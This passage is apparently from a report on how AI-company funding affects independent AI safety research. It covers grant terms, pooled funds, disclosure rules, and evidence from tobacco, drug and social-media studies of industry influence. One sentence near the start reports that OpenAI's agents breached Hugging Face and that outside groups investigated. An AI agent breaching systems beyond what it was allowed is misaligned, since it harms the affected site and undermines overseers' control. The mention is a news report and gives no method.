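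That link may soon matter much more. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The forecast depends on Anthropic and OpenAI listing on the stock market. If Berger is right, the budget for outside scrutiny of AI companies will rise and fall with their share prices.

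Still, charitable money has paid for some scrutiny. Coefficient Giving backs the nonprofit Redwood Research with a $36 million grant. When OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, Redwood was one of two outside groups that investigated, although OpenAI brought them in, which raises its own questions. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which published a long critique of the safety field's insularity and described Coefficient Giving's own ties within the field.

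A company's preferences can also reach researchers through charities. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to reverse-engineer a model's internal computations) "misguided" and attributed it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". If he is right, a group can follow Anthropic's preferences without taking its money.

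Even a government institute has ties to the companies. UK AISI employs senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it needs the companies' cooperation to keep its priority access to top models. So no funder in this field is completely independent of them. But two of the main reasons to worry about company grants are that the company sells a chatbot and can close a researcher's account, and neither is true of a charity. The charities' ties are a reason to ask them hard questions too, but they do not make a grant from OpenAI any safer.

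### Deciding grant by grant

A researcher can also decide whether to accept each grant based on its terms. Some of the most important terms are easy to overlook when a deadline is close.

If the company selects the grantees, industrial selection can occur no matter how much freedom they have afterwards. Having an outside body select them by its own criteria removes most of that risk.

Seeing results early also gives a company power, even without a veto. With a month's notice, it can prepare a rebuttal or change the model so that the finding looks out of date when it is published. A company can reasonably ask for a short, fixed period to correct errors or close a security hole, but not for an open-ended right to comment, because the researcher cannot know when it will end. Applicants do worry about this. One question in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) is whether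 publications need any kind of approval, given the number of funders in the background.

Access to models needs similar protection. A group that depends on free use of one model should know before starting a study whether it could afford to finish if it had to pay.

A grant's share of the group's budget matters as well as its size. A group that spends $500,000 a year could lose a $50,000 company grant and only have to cancel a few experiments. If the company provides $400,000, losing the grant would force the group to lay people off, and everyone in it knows that while writing up their results.

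The last question, and probably the most important, is whether the work judges the funder's own product. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford have an Alignment Project grant for work that does not. They are studying optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. It is hard to predict which of many possible solutions today's optimisers will settle on. Their method, Energy Conserving Descent, follows a known probability distribution, which could make the outcome easier to predict and steer. Other researchers can check the mathematics and run the method on their own models, and OpenAI loses nothing in particular if it fails.

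Now suppose that OpenAI pays a group to test whether ChatGPT gives teenagers dangerous advice. The result depends on how long the conversations last, which prompts the group tries and which answers it counts as dangerous rather than clumsy. These are judgement calls, and a reader cannot easily tell whether a slightly different choice would have doubled the reported rate of harm. OpenAI also has sales and lawsuits at stake. A professor could reasonably accept an OpenAI grant for the theory project and refuse one for this test, even if the sums and contracts were identical. Enough theory grants can still draw a department towards the topics companies like, but readers have much less reason to doubt the results.

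### Two programmes under these conditions

OpenAI has recently contributed to two programmes that other bodies set up. One, the Alignment Project, is meant to be a pooled fund, in which several donors contribute and a separate body chooses the grantees. The other is a research network on AI and children's safety, to which OpenAI committed $2 million in November 2026. In the table, "not stated" for the network means OpenAI did not give the information when it announced the money.

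| Condition | The Alignment Project | Child-safety research network |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the projects | UK AISI's reviewers and a moderation board; each funder may also score applications | Not stated |
| Who sees results first | Grantees send progress updates to UK AISI | Not stated |
| Who controls publication | The grant agreement sets the terms | Teams control their conclusions; negative results will appear |
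| OpenAI's share | About a fifth of the fund | $2 million of an unstated total |
| Whether the work judges OpenAI's products | Not in the example projects | Quite possibly |

OpenAI says its money only increased the number of already vetted projects the fund could support, and did not create a new selection process or influence the existing one. This is believable because OpenAI joined when the fund announced its first 60 grantees, after reviewers had assessed the proposals. But the guidance for that round allowed each funder to review and score full applications by its own criteria, and Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business were already among the funders. The companies may well not have used that right, but future applicants should still ask whether funders have it, because a fund in which donors can score proposals is only partly pooled.

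OpenAI also has a link to the advisers who guide the fund's research focus. UK AISI lists Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University as one of the seven, and Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* identifies him as an OpenAI board member. Kolter had that role before OpenAI gave any money, and the other advisers include Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known academics to warn about AI risk. One adviser in seven does not give OpenAI control, but grantees should know about the link.

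UK AISI has far more day-to-day power over the grantees than OpenAI does, because it pays them monthly in arrears, subject to milestone reports, and expects them to attend regular progress meetings. For a theorist worried about company influence, these are fairly good terms. Their main weakness is that the funding is short-term. UK AISI recommended projects of 6 to 24 months, and with no similar round likely in 2026, some groups will soon need a new funder, which may be a company.

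The child-safety network belongs to a coalition of governments, UN agencies, technology companies and civil society groups that began work in Geneva in July, as Global Issues' *New coalition puts children's rights at the centre of the AI age* (2026) reports. OpenAI signed the network's charter at the Paris Peace Forum. According to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*, the charter safeguards the programme's independence by leaving research teams in control of their conclusions and requiring findings to be published even if they are negative or inconclusive. That is a clear improvement on OpenAI's grants for research on teenagers, which encourage publication but do not require it.

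Researchers' control over their conclusions helps less if someone else chose the question. OpenAI's contribution supports "shared measurement work", meaning tools for measuring AI's risks and opportunities for children. Whoever designs these tools decides what counts as harm. A scale that records only explicit encouragement of self-harm will miss a child who stops talking to friends because the chatbot is easier company. OpenAI says in the same announcement that it looks forward to engaging with European policymakers on the EU Kids Act, so it may cite the network's measures to the people who regulate it.

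A researcher invited to join should find out who selects the teams, who approves the measures and whether contributors see results before the public does. If the coalition's governments and universities make those decisions, the grant looks acceptable even for work that covers ChatGPT. If the technology companies have a vote, a team that tests their products would do better to look for funding elsewhere.

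### Declaring credits and model access

None of these conditions helps readers who do not know that a tie exists. Journals therefore require authors to disclose recent ties to a company, whether through funding, employment or collaboration. A rule that counts only cash would miss much of what frontier labs provide. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' standard disclosure form already covers donated equipment, materials and drugs as well as money.

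The equivalent in AI safety is in-kind support, and a dollar threshold would not work well for it. One group may receive $1,000 in credits that it could easily have bought itself, while another tests an unreleased model that has no price and that the company can withdraw at any time. The second group depends on the company far more, yet it might have no dollar amount to declare.

A useful declaration would name the company, describe what it provided and give the list price where there is one. It would also state whether the company could end access during the study, whether it saw the draft, and whether the study tested the company's own model. This would take three or four sentences. For cases the rules don't cover, authors could use METR's test, under which they should declare an arrangement if a reasonable outsider would trust the paper less after learning of it.

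Authors do not always disclose who funded a study, and even when they do, readers cannot learn from the disclosure about studies that nobody funded.

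## Evidence on whether company money changes research

### Whether funding shifts results

Research on tobacco provides some striking evidence. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews from 1980 to 1995 on whether passive smoking harms health. Thirty-nine concluded that it does not, and authors with ties to the tobacco industry wrote 29 of those. Authors counted as having ties if they had received industry money or taken part in activities the industry sponsored.

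Two assessors scored the quality of each review without knowing who had written it or what Barnes and Bero hoped to learn. Barnes and Bero then tested whether quality, topic, year, peer review or ties to the tobacco industry predicted the conclusion that passive smoking is harmless, and only industry ties did. The odds of that conclusion were 88 times as high for authors with ties as for those without, although the sample was small and the true figure could plausibly be from 16 to 477.

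The BMJ's news item *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* wrongly reported this odds ratio as "88 times more likely". Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so they grow very large when something nearly always happens. At most 77 of the reviews had authors without ties, and 10 of those found no harm, which is at least 13%. Even if every review by authors with ties found no harm, those reviews were less than eight times as likely to do so as the others, which is still a huge difference.

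Barnes and Bero controlled for quality, so poor quality does not explain the difference. They could not tell whether the money changed anyone's mind, because the industry may have sought out scientists who already doubted the harm, a process known as industrial selection.

Bero also worked on a much larger study of medical research, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017). It reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. Each paper compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the papers drew on more than 8,000 trials. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common in company-sponsored studies.

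| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 |

If 60 of every 100 independent trials favour a drug, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 76 of every 100 company-sponsored trials do. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for this ratio, low for conclusions and very low for harms. Conclusions also matched results less often in company-sponsored studies, so a doctor who reads only the conclusions of these studies is more likely to be misled.

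Company-sponsored trials were no worse than others on random assignment, follow-up or selective reporting, and they were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment). These checks rule out some kinds of sloppiness, but a perfectly blinded trial can still compare a new drug with too low a dose of the old one, or measure the wrong thing, as the heart-rhythm trials did by counting regular heartbeats instead of deaths. There may also be an innocent explanation for the favourable results, since companies may mostly pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work. Lundh and colleagues write that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, but a comparison of this kind can't establish that sponsorship is the cause.

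A second funder may make some difference to the results of company-funded research. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with company funding. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of the trials funded only by companies and in 80% of those that also had other funders. The comparison includes no trials without company money, and the trials that companies fund jointly may differ in kind from those they fund alone.

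Company-funded studies sometimes report smaller benefits for a product than other studies do. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled 49 animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, and found larger benefits in the studies without company money. Even so, 18 of 19 company-sponsored studies drew favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of 28 of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. A company that uses animal studies to decide whether to pay for human trials has a reason to want cautious estimates, because an inflated one could lead it to pay for a trial that fails. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that researchers know less about the effects of company funding on basic science than on clinical trials.

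### When the company controls the analysis or the product

Studies of social media show in more detail how a result can depend on the company. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) compared the statistical standards in research involving Meta. When Meta's researchers looked for benefits to well-being, they accepted a result as significant if chance would produce one like it less than 10% of the time, rather than the usual 5%.

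Meta's joint project with academics on the 2020 US election used a stricter standard because it tested many outcomes at once. Staying off the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The probability of a result at least that large by chance was 1.5% before correcting for the number of tests and 7.6% after, so the researchers did not count the effect as significant. Under the looser standard used for well-being, it would have counted. The correction was good practice, but evidence of harm had to meet a stricter standard than evidence of benefit.

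Meta also changed its product while academics were studying it. One Meta-funded study of Facebook's news feed ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. For much of that time, Facebook was using a temporary algorithm that cut users' views of misinformation by at least 24%, according to University College Dublin's account of a later analysis by Bagchi, Grabowicz and colleagues. By March 2021, Facebook was again promoting more untrustworthy news. The study did not make clear that it had covered an unusual period, so readers could easily conclude that the normal algorithm was good at limiting misinformation. Startup Daily reports that the researchers conceded their results "might have been different" if Facebook had changed the algorithm in another way, but maintained that the findings still held.

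An unfunded group studying Facebook that autumn would have had the same problem, although it might have suspected it sooner. *Reply to González-Bailón et al* raises a related difficulty. When academics rely on a platform's own system for classifying posts, other scientists cannot properly replicate the work, and if the paper does not mention this, reviewers cannot judge it either.

### Whether funding shifts topics

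In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and some of their sister journals. They searched public records for ties between the 1,210 authors and Meta, X, Google or Microsoft that were recent enough for the journal to require disclosure. The disclosure period is three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*.

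In 49% of the papers, at least one author had a tie to a company. Collaboration was the most common tie, ahead of funding, so companies did not necessarily pay for half the research. Only 21% of the scientists had ties, but the share of papers is higher because one such author is enough for a paper to count. For example, if each of a paper's four authors has an independent one-in-five chance of a tie, the paper has a 59% chance of including at least one author with a tie.

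Bak-Coleman and colleagues then sorted the papers into five topics by shared references. If ties had nothing to do with topic, about half the papers on each topic would have had them. That was roughly true of mental health, social networks and political behaviour. Ties were more common in research on users who share misinformation, much of which tests how people respond to false headlines. They were rare in research on platform dynamics, the topic most likely to reveal harm from the platforms.

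There were nearly twice as many papers on sharing misinformation as on platform dynamics, but they averaged half as many citations each. Greater scientific interest in the topic therefore probably does not explain the extra papers. Company support may explain them, though Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot prove it. They also cannot tell whether companies changed scientists' priorities or picked scientists who already had the priorities the companies favored. A third possibility is that experiments with thousands of users need a company's money or help more than mathematical work on networks does.

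Company support was heavily concentrated. The researchers added up the years in which each author had received funding from, or collaborated with, each company, and the top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the total. Authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had a tie to a company. This could be because companies seek out prominent scientists or because company support helps scientists become prominent.

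*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers from five companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with papers from six US universities. It used an AI model to select 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from 9,439 on generative AI. Because the study compares papers by where their authors work, it does not show what happens when a company gives a professor a grant.

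Safety was the subject of 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities' papers, with credit for each paper divided among institutions by their share of its authors. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and left most work on ethics and bias to universities. Universities wrote about 2.3 papers for each company paper overall, but on misinformation they wrote 53 and the companies wrote 8. On accuracy, which covers hallucinations and coding errors, universities wrote 28 and companies wrote 24. Companies have a commercial reason to study accuracy because customers notice wrong answers.

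Strauss and colleagues stress that only 4% of company papers dealt with high-risk uses and harms after release, such as medical advice or persuasion, but the figure for universities was only 6%. Both figures are low partly because the count relied on keywords in titles and abstracts, which miss some papers. If university researchers neglect the same subjects, company incentives are unlikely to be the whole explanation. University researchers may lack the data, since companies hold the records of how people use their products and outsiders rarely see them.

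Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used acknowledgements to identify the funders of 49,811 papers at ten leading AI conferences. They found that companies had funded about 10% of the papers from 2018 to 2022. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or nonprofit funding and 10 for papers that named no funder. This gap may exist because companies pick groups that other researchers already cite, or fund tools that many people use.

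The differences in subject matter were small. In company-funded papers, 77% of citations went to their ten most-cited fields, compared with 75% for papers with other funding and 72% for those with none. The paper also describes company-funded research as insular because it cites other company-funded work slightly more than average, but publicly funded papers and unfunded papers had an even stronger tendency to cite work in their own funding category. These results do not suggest that company money has transformed the topics of AI research in general, but the field categories are too broad to show whether a safety group had moved from studying harm to users to studying jailbreaks.

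### Whether disclosure repairs the problem

Disclosure helps only if authors do it. A reader could have identified a company tie in 20% of the social media papers, while Bak-Coleman and colleagues found one in 49%. Of the 227 papers whose authors explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had disclosable ties.

Some of these authors may not have thought that a joint paper with a Google researcher counted as a company tie. That is probably not the main reason for nondisclosure, though, because the mix of funding, collaboration and employment was similar whether or not authors disclosed their ties. Authors with many years of company support were not clearly better at declaring it than newcomers, and disclosure did not clearly improve over time.

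Public records also miss a lot of company funding. The researchers checked them against the CVs of academics who had edited the papers, and the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. This figure is imprecise because it comes from a small group of editors, but it suggests that 49% is an undercount. Among the papers that had an academic editor, 35% had one with a recent company tie, and none of those papers mentioned the tie.

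Of the 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named, 30% had recent ties as well. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the papers had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a company tie. This estimate is less certain than the other figures because it assumes that anonymous reviewers have ties as often as named ones.

Medical journals have had disclosure rules for much longer, and authors still break them. Mesa, in *Most Medical Papers Didn’t Disclose Industry Payments*, reports on an analysis of 62 clinical trial reports from two leading journals in 2017, in which 81% of authors failed to disclose industry payments. Even a paper that declares company funding may leave out the company's role in the study, which is what readers most need to know. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* found 95 statin trials that declared company funding,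 and only 20 of them described that role.

*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. At least one author worked for a company in 28% of the papers overall, and in more than a third of those from 2024. Under 3% of the papers had only company authors, so about a quarter had both company and academic authors.

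Anyone can see those ties because authors list their employers on the first page. A university author's company grant, consulting work or free credits are harder to spot. When Bosten and Kleinberg wrote, the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the field's main conferences, did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest. They suggest adding a short statement or a checkbox to the submission form.

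Even with full disclosure, readers would have to judge how much to discount a paper. For drug trials, the Cochrane ratios give a rough guide to how much more often sponsored studies come out favourably, but there is no such figure for AI safety. Citations also don't show whether readers discount papers with company ties. Papers about social media that had such ties received about twice as much attention as those without, but in most cases readers had no way of knowing about the tie.

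Most disclosure rules also cover only the past, but a researcher may care more about the next job. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard for overlooking past consulting, recent employment and pending job offers. The standard also does nothing about evaluators who go easy on a company hoping to be invited back. Bak-Coleman illustrates this with an invented evaluator, so the post identifies a gap in the rules but not an actual case of bias.

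The social media study is a good example of disclosure. One author was senior personnel on a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018, though he received no money from it, and two belong to a university centre that has had funding and cloud credits from Microsoft. The authors declare all of this, so readers can take it into account if they think it matters.

### Whether the findings carry over to AI safety

No known study compares the conclusions of company-funded AI safety papers with those of other papers in the field. The evidence therefore has to come from other fields, and it applies much better to some kinds of safety research than to others.

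Frontier labs have almost the same control over the product being studied as Facebook had. A lab can update its chatbot halfway through a study, as Facebook did with its news feed. Testing a fixed version of the model sometimes avoids this, but that version may not be the one the public uses. Labs also hold the data. In the Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *State of Independent Technology Research 2026* (2026), 72% of the independent AI researchers surveyed called developers' lack of transparency a major barrier to their work. All the respondents were members of the coalition, which campaigns for better access, so the share may be lower in the field as a whole.

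Selection also affects AI safety research, since frontier labs choose most of their own grantees. If labs keep funding the same few groups, as social media companies seem to have done, those groups could dominate such a small field fairly quickly.

The size of the effect on results in other industries is much harder to apply to AI safety. Reviewers had to judge whether passive smoking was harmful, and the tobacco industry badly needed them to conclude that it wasn't. Much AI safety research, such as work on how a model stores facts, doesn't address a question to which a lab needs a particular answer. A lab that plans to build a safeguard on a grantee's method also needs to know whether the method works, much like a drug company deciding whether to go ahead with human trials. Tests of whether a released chatbot harms teenagers are closer to the passive smoking reviews.

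*Epistemic Corruption* points out that medical researchers could measure the effect of funding because most trial reports declare who paid, and trials of similar treatments are often alike enough to compare. Safety papers vary more, but a similar test would be possible for those that ask models from several companies the same questions. For example, groups with OpenAI funding might report harmful answers from OpenAI's model 8% of the time and from Anthropic's 12% of the time, while groups with Anthropic funding might report 14% and 10%. The second set of groups may have used harder questions, but that would raise both figures, so it would not explain why each set found its own funder's model safer.

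Bak-Coleman is already compiling ties between AI companies, charities and academic researchers for a separate project, which could supply some of the funding data. A pattern like the one above would still not distinguish pressure from selection. That would require following the same groups from before their first company grant until well after it. Bosten and Kleinberg propose much the same test for researchers who take company jobs, comparing the researchers' papers before and after the move.
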